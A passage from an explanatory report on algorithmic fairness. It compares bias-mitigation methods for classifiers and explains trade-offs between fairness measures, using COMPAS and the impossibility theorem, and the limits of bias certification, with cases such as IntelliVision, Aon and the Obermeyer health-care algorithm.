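| Adjustment after training | 80.3% | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

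On average, adversarial debiasing reduced accuracy by four points and left the gap in selection rates almost unchanged. This looks more like a failure of training than a limit of the method. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their training carefully and nearly equalised men's and women's error rates on the same data, losing 1.5 points of accuracy. The 2025 paper covered ten strengths for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5, and fifteen for its own penalty, from a millionth to 150. So the comparison is decent evidence that adversarial debiasing is hard to use, but weak evidence about how well it can work.

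The direct parity penalty nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, so a developer who wanted equal opportunity would have done better without the penalty.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran a much larger comparison of methods that work during training, with 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. (This is a different Han from the one who tested diverse adversaries on tweets.) The HSIC penalty gave the best overall balance between accuracy and equal selection rates, but did less well on images. Results for adversarial debiasing varied widely, and increasing the adversary's strength did not reliably reduce the gap.

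Han and colleagues also tested LAFTR, a method in which the adversary reads a hidden layer instead of the predictions. It had the most stable fairness results of any method they tried, so adversarial training isn't always unstable. But Wadsworth and colleagues had found their hidden-layer version less stable than the one that read predictions. Details of design and tuning probably matter more than where the adversary is attached.

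The best evidence for setting thresholds after training comes from Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against this method. Researchers often required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap. The comparisons also started from different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model was more accurate.

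Their solution, "unprocessing", removes a model's fairness adjustment as far as possible. For each model, however it was trained, they find the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness, which shows how good its scores are. They then pick the model with the best scores and set new thresholds that limit the gap in error rates between groups to each of a range of values.

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from US census surveys, using 20 combinations of model type and fairness method with 50 settings each. At every level of disparity, the most accurate model, once its thresholds were adjusted, matched or beat all the others within the margin of error. Their additional tests, which brought the total to 11,000 models, gave the same result. Hardt has an interest in this result because he co-invented the threshold method in 2016, but the rival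 methods were tuned generously and the thresholds needed no tuning.

The other methods were still useful even when thresholds were available. On three of the five tasks, the model with the best scores had been trained with a fairness method, possibly because some of these methods use far more computing power. One took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

This result seems to conflict with the Adult table, where adjustment after training had the lowest accuracy. The difference may come from requiring exactly equal rates, one of the errors Cruz and Hardt describe, but the 2025 paper gives too little detail to tell.

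The two large studies are compatible, because Han and colleagues mainly compared selection rates and Cruz and Hardt compared error rates. Neither study tested the method that did best in the other. Cruz and Hardt left out adversarial debiasing and HSIC, and Han and colleagues left out thresholds. Cruz and Hardt also used only tabular data, for which standard methods probably produce scores close to the best possible, and theory predicts that thresholds will do well when scores are that good. Whether they do well for images and text, where models' scores may be further from ideal, is still an open question.

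Both studies also depend on datasets that may be poor tests of fairness. Han and colleagues found that some popular datasets have little disparity to remove, or a disparity that changes from run to run. In the German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, an ordinary model's gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method could easily appear to help by chance. Han and colleagues also advise against using three of the five census tasks that Cruz and Hardt used. This criticism applies less to Cruz and Hardt because they compared four racial groups instead of two, which raised the gap in error rates on the income task from 16 points to 38.

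Differences in data preparation also add noise to comparisons between methods. Accuracy reported on the Adult data varies by as much as 17 points across papers, which is far more than the difference between most fairness methods.

For tabular data, a developer who can legally use group membership in each decision should first try separate thresholds for each group. Where the law forbids this, as in US hiring, a direct penalty or a search among models is easier to control than an adversary. The penalty should target the gap the developer cares about. All of these studies used public research datasets, which may differ from a company's own cases, so the developer still needs to compare the methods on its own data.

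### When the deployer cannot retrain the model

Many organisations buy a model or write prompts for a general-purpose one, so they can't change how it was trained.

A buyer who receives scores can still lower the threshold for everyone, which raised the impact ratio in the earlier bell-curve example. An employer would then have many more candidates to assess and would need another way to choose among them, perhaps a work sample or a structured interview. Where the law allows thresholds that differ by group, the buyer can set them with free software from Cruz and Hardt, which works with any model that produces scores. The buyer needs to know each person's group and, to equalise error rates, how past cases turned out.

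A buyer that receives only "recommend" or "do not recommend" has to ask the vendor for the scores or for a different threshold. It can also ask whether the vendor has searched for less discriminatory versions, and what it found. Upstart's model served several banks, each with its own lending criteria, but Relman Colfax attributed the disparities it measured mainly to the shared model. A bank could therefore do little to reduce them by changing its own criteria. It would have more influence when negotiating the contract, when it could ask for the right to test the model on its own applicants and for notice of every update.

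A deployer using a general-purpose language model can search among prompts instead of models, and Hays and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to choose among randomly sampled ones. An employer could write a set of prompts, draw from them at random and run each one on the same test résumés. It would discard any prompt with which the model identified too few qualified people, then keep the one with the smallest gap. The guarantee doesn't hold if the employer rewrites each prompt after seeing the last result, because the rule assumes that every draw is independent. Most people improve prompts this way, so few deployers will have a valid guarantee unless they plan for it.

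The test should include everything the real prompt will contain, because realistic details brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests of chat models. The employer should then check the chosen prompt on new résumés and repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model.

If no threshold or prompt reduces the gap enough, the deployer can stop using the tool or give it a smaller role, such as scheduling interviews instead of deciding who gets one.

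## Accuracy, conflicting fairness measures and who bears the cost

Every method for reducing a disparity is designed to improve a particular measure of fairness. When base rates differ between groups, improving a classifier by one measure can make it worse by another, so the developer has to choose between them. The choice can also reduce accuracy, and the people harmed sometimes belong to the group the developer wanted to help.

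### Equal error rates, unequal selection rates

A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus its share of unsuitable people times its false positive rate. Suppose 50% of applicants in group 1 and 30% in group 2 are suitable. In both groups, the classifier recommends 70% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people, so it satisfies equalized odds.

Group 1: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

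Group 2: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%

The impact ratio is 0.70 (28 ÷ 40), which fails the four-fifths rule. The 12-point gap equals the difference in base rates (20 points) multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates (60 points). The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier recommends unsuitable people as often as suitable ones, which would make it useless. A more accurate classifier widens the gap. A perfect one would recommend 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, for a ratio of 0.60.

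To raise group 2's selection rate to 40%, the employer would have to recommend more unsuitable people from that group. Only 30% of the group is suitable, so even if the classifier found every suitable person, the other 10 points would have to come from unsuitable people. The false positive rate would then be at least 14% (10 ÷ 70).

Equal selection rates do not guarantee similar error rates. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove that two groups can have identical selection rates while their true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points. For example, if half of each group is suitable, a classifier could select the suitable half of one group and the unsuitable half of the other.

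### The COMPAS dispute

Equal error rates also conflict with equal precision, which is the share of recommended people who turn out to be suitable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them with an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is the precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. With the same base rates as before, suppose the classifier has a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. For 100 people in each group, the counts are:

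| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable people recommended (70% of them) | 35 | 21 |
| Everyone recommended, at 70% precision | 50 | 30 |
| Unsuitable people recommended | 15 | 9 |
| All unsuitable people | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

An unsuitable person in group 1 is more than twice as likely to get a recommendation. The developer can't fix this without changing the precision or the false negative rate in at least one group.

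A conflict of this kind lay behind a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Here a "positive" prediction is bad for the person who receives it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counted medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend:

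| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the data | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated a higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed out that the tool's precision was roughly equal for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica replied that this was how the tool looked to its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to people it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

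The two sides mostly disagreed about which measure mattered. If COMPAS had had the same precision (61.4%) and false negative rate (37.4%) for both groups as it had overall, its false positive rates would, by the identity, have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found.

The base rates are open to question. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. A more serious problem is that the data records arrests, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and some high-risk predictions counted as correct only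 because of who the police chose to arrest.

The identity also does not make the unequal errors harmless. Chouldechova shows that if every defendant rated high-risk receives the same extra penalty, the average difference between groups is that penalty multiplied by the difference in how often the tool rates their members high-risk. Suppose a medium or high score adds six months in jail. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 1.3 months more on average than white defendants (6 × 0.214).

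### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% are truly positive.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
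- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of positive people and y the average score of negative people, with both the same across groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, p:

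p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging this gives

p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0).

Suppose the base rates are 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, and a calibrated score averages 0.6 for positive people in both groups. The score must then average 0.40 for negative people in group 1 and 0.17 for those in group 2.

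Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, so replacing the software with a judge who estimates probabilities would not remove the conflict.

The theorem leaves open which condition to give up, and the choice depends largely on what happens to the people the classifier selects. If a high score leads to jail, false positives do the most harm. If it leads to drug treatment or tutoring, the people the classifier misses may have the stronger complaint.

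### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Sometimes a classifier cannot meet a fairness requirement without losing accuracy. Suppose a perfect classifier is applied to two groups of 100 people, with 50 suitable people in one and 30 in the other. To equalize selection rates, the developer must change at least 20 correct decisions, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 90% at best. Requiring equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy here, because a perfect classifier already satisfies it.

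When a classifier is imperfect, the accuracy lost by reducing a gap between groups depends on which decisions change. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that changing the most borderline decisions first achieves a given impact ratio with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 45% chance of being suitable. Rejecting them all produces about 45 mistakes and recommending them all produces about 55, so the change adds about ten mistakes. For 100 applicants with a 20% chance, it would add about 60. The first reductions in a gap therefore add relatively few mistakes, and later ones add more.

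Rivas and Frank measured a substantial loss of accuracy on the Adult census data. They limited the gap between men's and women's average scores while also training the models to withstand small, deliberate changes to the inputs. This training is also called "adversarial training", but it doesn't use a second model to predict people's groups. In a simple model, a moderate limit cut the gap in selection rates from 18.5 points to 9.1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, fell from 74.0% to 69.1%. In a small neural network, the gap fell from 18.3 points to 10.0 and balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 74.3%. The training against input changes may have affected these losses, so they aren't a good guide to ordinary models.

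Other researchers have found almost no cost. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited places:

| Programme | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach for people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | Limited by staffing | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
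| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students older than usual for their grade and others |
| Help for school fundraising projects | 1,000 projects | School poverty levels |

The first three programmes were real projects with government agencies, and the fourth was hypothetical, based on public data. Before any adjustment, the models were much better at finding people in need in some groups than in others. In the Kansas data, for example, the share of at-risk people whom the models found was at least 40% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise these shares, keeping the total number of places the same. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

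Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the limited number of places is part of the explanation. When a programme can help only the people at highest risk, those just above and just below the threshold are nearly equally likely to need help. Suppose the Kansas programme replaced 40 people who had a 55% chance of returning to jail with 40 who had a 52% chance. On average, it would reach about one fewer person in need out of 500. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of accuracy where places are less scarce, or where the model predicts much less accurately for one group.

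These findings are compatible with Rivas and Frank's. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates and used group membership in each decision. Rivas and Frank pushed towards equal selection rates, despite very different base rates, without giving the model each person's sex. An employer or lender in Rivas and Frank's position shouldn't rely on the more encouraging results from public programmes. A developer also can't always avoid the loss of accuracy by searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, because in an initial test on the Kansas data, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity.

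All these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the labels are biased, a model with lower measured accuracy may make better decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a course, and 40 of each are good enough, but past reviewers wrongly rejected 10 of the 40 women. A model that copies the reviewers has an accuracy of 100% against their decisions. A model that accepts exactly the 80 good applicants makes no mistakes, but its measured accuracy is 95% because it disagrees with the reviewers about those 10 women. A researcher comparing the two would report that fairness lowers accuracy by five points.

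This argument is right about the measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show that any particular correction is right. Equal selection rates happen to be correct in the example because the two groups are equally good. If 40 men and 35 women had been good enough, equal rates would have overcorrected. To find out which case applies, a developer needs evidence beyond the labels, such as a second review of a sample of applications by people who can't see the applicants' sex. Without such evidence, a developer should describe a loss of accuracy as a loss of agreement with past decisions.

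### Making one group worse off

A developer can close a gap by improving results for the worse-off group, worsening them for the better-off group, or both. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second option "levelling down" when it benefits no one else.

Their main example is cancer screening. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the white patients who will develop lung cancer but only 60% of the Black patients who will. The hospital flags more borderline Black patients until it catches 70%, and decides that going further would produce too many false alarms. It could close the remaining ten-point gap by flagging fewer white patients, but the tool would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop lung cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

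No sensible hospital would deliberately lower one group's rate to satisfy a fairness criterion, but software can do so automatically. A typical method looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the criterion. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the method changes them in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions that the classifier is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more.

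Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a standard example from the Fairlearn toolkit, with slightly more complex models, and found this pattern under all three criteria they tried. They also cite research on image classifiers in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Developers can easily miss this because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

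Rivas and Frank's results show how lopsided the change can be. In their simple model, the share of men predicted to have high incomes fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by about one point. The share of high-earning men the model correctly identified fell by 15.8 points, while the share of high-earning women rose by 4.5 points. In the neural network, the true positive rate had been about nine points higher for men and ended up about nine points higher for women. These are averages of only three runs, and the gaps varied by about five points between runs. But the 2025 comparison of methods in the previous section also found that a penalty for unequal selection rates could widen the gap in true positive rates.

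Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. The hospital could require the tool to catch at least 70% of future cancers in each group and then choose the most accurate classifier that does so. It would gain nothing by lowering the rate for white patients. On the Adult data, increasing the minimum selection rate raised the lower group's rate until it matched the higher group's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell a long way as the minimum approached 100%, because fewer than a quarter of the people in the data had high incomes.

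Minimum rates make most sense when one person's gain doesn't require another's loss. An employer with ten jobs can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to levelling down doesn't apply here, because the loss is necessary for someone else's gain. Medical screening can involve the same trade-off if a hospital has a limited number of scanners. A higher selection rate also isn't always a benefit, since a lender that approves more people who can't repay will harm some of them.

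Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is occasionally justified. When campaigners challenged the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the legal question was resolved. This helped nobody directly, but it was temporary and put pressure on the state to extend the right to everyone. A developer could likewise hold back a tool that works well for only one group. But the developer would be deciding this openly and for a stated purpose, whereas a training algorithm lowers a group's results without anyone deciding that it should.

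### Reshuffling people within groups

Where the law forbids separate thresholds for different groups, as in US hiring, developers can use methods that need each person's group only during training, such as adversarial debiasing. The classifier then has to narrow the gap between groups using other inputs that differ between them, and those inputs describe some members of a group better than others.

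Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the effect with invented hiring data. Past employers hired on experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of it compared with 5 for women. The data also includes hair length, which is irrelevant to the job but greater on average among women. The researchers trained a classifier to equalise hiring rates without showing it anyone's sex. The classifier nearly equalised them by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and several less experienced men with long hair were hired.

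One study used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They then trained a classifier to reduce the resulting gap. Of the 43 test applicants who lost a place because of reducing the gap, five were women whose other details, such as country and research interests, resembled those of male applicants.

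*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a classifier favours applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This puts a woman who wants to enter machine learning at a disadvantage because few women did so before her, and it may deepen the pattern that the adjustment was meant to offset.

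Using proxies also limits how far the gap can close. Lipton and colleagues prove that, at the same selection rates, a classifier that doesn't use group membership is never more accurate than the best one with separate thresholds for each group. On the admissions data, their group-blind method could not raise the impact ratio above 0.78. Separate thresholds raised it to almost 1 and reduced accuracy by less than one additional point. Separate thresholds also preserved the ranking of applicants within each sex, so no woman lost her place to a lower-ranked woman.

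The proof covers adversarial debiasing whenever the predictor doesn't take group membership as an input, although the experiments used a different method. It compares the best possible classifiers, so it doesn't guarantee that thresholds will perform better on a small or unrepresentative data set.

An employer that can't legally use separate thresholds may reply that the comparison is irrelevant because it can only choose between an adjustment that works through proxies and no adjustment. Five women among 43 rejected applicants may also seem acceptable if more women get in overall. That is a fair reply, but the employer can still reduce the harm. It can remove inputs like hair length that have no bearing on the job and only help reveal the group. It can also compare decisions before and after the adjustment and examine the cases that changed. This would show whether well-qualified women are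 losing places to weaker candidates, which selection rates don't show.

### Subgroups hidden by the averages

A classifier can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating Black women badly, as in the earlier example with four subgroups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, compare this to drawing electoral districts in a way that hides an unfair result. It can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that must equalise the averages for race and for sex is not required to equalise anything else.

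Checking every subgroup becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 possible combinations, most of which would contain very few people. A developer also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define using protected attributes, such as "women over 50".

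Finding the worst-treated subgroup is provably as hard as a standard machine learning problem that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Ordinary training algorithms often do well enough in practice, though, so a developer can train a model, called the auditor, to search for the subgroup. As in adversarial debiasing, one model makes decisions and a second checks them for problems, but the auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest fairness violation instead of predicting each person's group. The first model then changes its decisions to reduce that violation, and the auditor searches again.

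*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* reports success with this approach on crime data with 18 protected attributes. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up on four data sets, found that classifiers trained to be fair on one attribute at a time still treated some subgroups substantially worse. Fixing this reduced accuracy only slightly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, says the same problem affects adversarial debiasing. This is plausible, given the earlier example of separate adversaries for race and sex, but the follow-up's abstract doesn't list adversarial debiasing among the methods compared.

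Small subgroups remain the hardest to protect. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population, partly because estimates for a handful of people are unreliable. A 50-point disparity affecting 1% of people therefore counts the same as a one-point disparity affecting half of them. Rodolfa and colleagues found a related problem in Kansas, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of the data. Choosing the best model separately for each group worked poorly for Hispanic people, apparently because a model could look good on so few people by luck. The method became competitive only when the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%. Developers can collect more records from a small group or combine several years of data, but until they do, the group's disparity may appear small only because there is too little data to measure it.

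## Why no model can be certified free of bias

A test can show only that a classifier treats certain groups similarly by a certain measure, not that it is free of bias. Even so, companies have advertised hiring tests and face recognition software as objective or bias-free, sometimes when their own data or public test results suggested otherwise.

### IntelliVision's "zero bias" software

IntelliVision makes face recognition software for home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias", which the company attributed to training on millions of faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, and it had no tests to support the claim.

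Public test results were evidence against IntelliVision's claim. The company submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that measures the accuracy of face recognition. The agency published results on its website showing that the error rates differed by sex and region of birth, so a careful customer could have checked the claim while the company was still making it.

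The FTC announced in December 2024 that its commissioners had voted 5–0 to accept a settlement with IntelliVision. The settlement became final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. But the FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it for 20 years from claiming that its face recognition is unbiased unless it has competent and reliable tests to support the claim. Each violation could cost up to $51,744.

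The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. But it has kept pursuing false advertising. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved marketing to other businesses, so a vendor that sells only to employers can still face FTC action.

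### Aon's hiring tests

Aon sells personality and ability tests to employers and says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked the FTC to investigate Aon's advertising. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes web pages that promised "no adverse impact" and described talent assessments as "scientifically proven" not to be biased against any group. A guide for applicants said there was "no possibility of bias" because nobody supervised the online tests.

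Aon's technical manuals reported that Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers on gridChallenge, a memory test. On switchChallenge, a logic test, the gap in one study was 1.21 standard deviations. Aon's own scale counts a gap of 0.8 or more as large.

The effect on hiring depends on the pass mark. If Black and white applicants' gridChallenge scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a pass mark that 80% of white applicants reach would be reached by 64% of Black applicants, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the pass mark were set so that 50% of white applicants passed, 32% of Black applicants would pass, for an impact ratio of 0.63. Aon could fairly say that some employers would see no adverse impact, but its advertising didn't limit the claim to some employers.

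The ACLU's evidence on disability is weaker. ADEPT-15, Aon's personality test, asks people to choose between statements about themselves. The ACLU's client remembered one about having difficulty telling how someone feels from their face, which closely resembles a question clinicians use to screen for autism. The resemblance is a good reason to test how autistic people score, but it doesn't show what the result would be. Aon claimed it designed the test to have minimal score differences by disability. According to the test's manual, outside lawyers reviewed the statements and changed words such as "seeing" to "noticing", which might help blind applicants but wouldn't reveal a gap in autistic applicants' scores.

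The FTC doesn't appear to have taken any public action against Aon. The agency later decided to stop pursuing disparate impact cases, which weakens the ACLU's argument that selling a discriminatory test is an unfair practice, but not the ACLU's separate argument that the advertising was false.

The ACLU had also helped its client file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, apparently the one Dustin Jones filed in November 2023. The EEOC dismissed Jones's charge and told him he could sue. In December 2025 he sued Aon and MarketStar, a company that had used Aon's tests when he applied for a sales job. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) says he also had interviews, so he will have to show that the test scores contributed to his rejection. The complaint also misapplies the four-fifths rule by comparing groups' average scores instead of their selection rates. No court appears to have ruled on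 his claims yet.

### "Bias" has several meanings

Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, supported the case against IntelliVision but did not want it to settle the definition of "bias". In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he pointed out that unequal error rates are only one possible definition. Other definitions might depend on what the developers intended, how carefully they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups.

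Ferguson concluded that a seller who means something specific by "bias" has to say so, and that a seller who doesn't must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. For many classifiers, no such evidence could exist. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a classifier generally can't have both equal error rates and equal precision, so evidence that it meets one standard will be evidence that it fails the other. A seller can avoid this problem by naming its measure, but then it is claiming only that the classifier has, for example, equal false positive rates, not that it is free of bias.

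This argument doesn't cover every product. Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person can be tested on data with the same share of true matches in each group. When base rates are equal, equal error rates also produce equal precision and selection rates. IntelliVision's claim was mathematically possible in this sense, but the company had no evidence for it.

### Someone has to choose the target

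A model can predict its target equally well for every group and still treat one group badly if the target was a poor choice. A well-known example is the health care algorithm mentioned earlier, which used spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital.

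The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex needs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs, so the algorithm worked as designed. But care for Black patients with a given number of chronic illnesses cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number. At the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. If the algorithm had treated equally sick people equally, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

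Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it didn't discriminate.

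The repair shows that developers can find and improve a bad target, but not that the new target is neutral. A count of chronic conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people with poor access to care. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most, and a certificate based on comparing the model's predictions with its target can't settle that.

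### Groups that nobody recorded

Testers can compare only the groups they can identify. US employers generally can't ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, so hiring records rarely show who is autistic or depressed. The records rarely note accents either. Aon's video interview tool, vidAssess-AI, transcribes speech before scoring it, so applicants whose accents cause transcription errors could get lower scores without anyone noticing the pattern.

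The vendor could recruit volunteers willing to disclose this information, which would be worth doing for groups with an obvious risk, such as autistic people taking a personality test. However, volunteers may differ from real applicants, and no company can recruit enough people from every group and combination of groups. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) handles such gaps better by listing them. The entry for gridChallenge says it is unknown whether anyone has analysed its effects on disabled people or on combinations of groups.

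It is hard for a vendor to show that its model can't detect a group and so can't discriminate against it. Even after adversarial training, a new classifier can often recover group information from the model. If no records show who belongs to the group, the vendor has no labels to train an adversary or check the result.

### A sample can't prove zero

Even when the tester knows everyone's group, a sample gives only a range of plausible values. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from

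ratio ÷ e^(1.96 × s) to ratio × e^(1.96 × s)

where e is about 2.718 and

s = √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ]

As before, p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. If a tester repeated the test on many new samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true ratio.

Suppose a classifier selects exactly 50 of 100 people in each group. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, and s is √0.02, or about 0.14. The interval runs from 0.76 to 1.32, so the result is consistent with a classifier that fails the four-fifths rule in either direction. Larger samples narrow the interval:

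| People in each group | 95% interval when 50% of each group is selected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 to 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

Paired tests have the same limit. If changing the name on 1,000 résumés never changes the result, it could still change up to 0.3% of results in general, or about 3,000 in a million similar applications.

A vendor could reasonably argue that the gap need not be exactly zero. With 10,000 people in each group, it could make a strong claim about how small the gap is. But it would have to say how small a gap it considers acceptable, and the claim would cover only the selection rates it had measured.

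### Results expire

An impact ratio describes one version of a model, used in one way on one set of people. Aon says that ADEPT-15 suits jobs at every level and that employers can use all 15 of its personality traits or just some. Scoring only "Liveliness" (being outgoing and energetic) is effectively a different test from scoring only "Flexibility", so the impact ratio for one is little evidence of the ratio for the other.

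Whether a model appears biased can depend as much on the population as on the test. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used census data to predict outcomes such as income and found that a model adjusted to be fair in one US state might not be fair in another. The pymetrics records show a similar problem in real hiring, where models the company had trained to avoid adverse impact still produced it for some positions.

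A vendor would catch many problems by testing its model after every update, but each test covers decisions that applicants have already received. The result is good evidence about the next month's decisions only if the applicants, the pass mark and the model stay much the same.

### Is a model less biased than a person?

A vendor could accept all these points and reply that its model only has to be less biased than the recruiters it replaces, since nobody certifies them as free of bias either. A model is also easier to inspect, for instance with paired tests, while a recruiter may not know why one applicant seemed better than another.

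This is a good argument for comparing the two, but the results vary. Some of the best evidence for automation comes from the small-business loans that the US government guaranteed during the pandemic. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their loan processing. Removing human prejudice was only part of the explanation, because automation also made small loans cheaper to process. The banks also faced no credit risk, so the software didn't have to predict who would repay, the task in which biased data would do the most damage.

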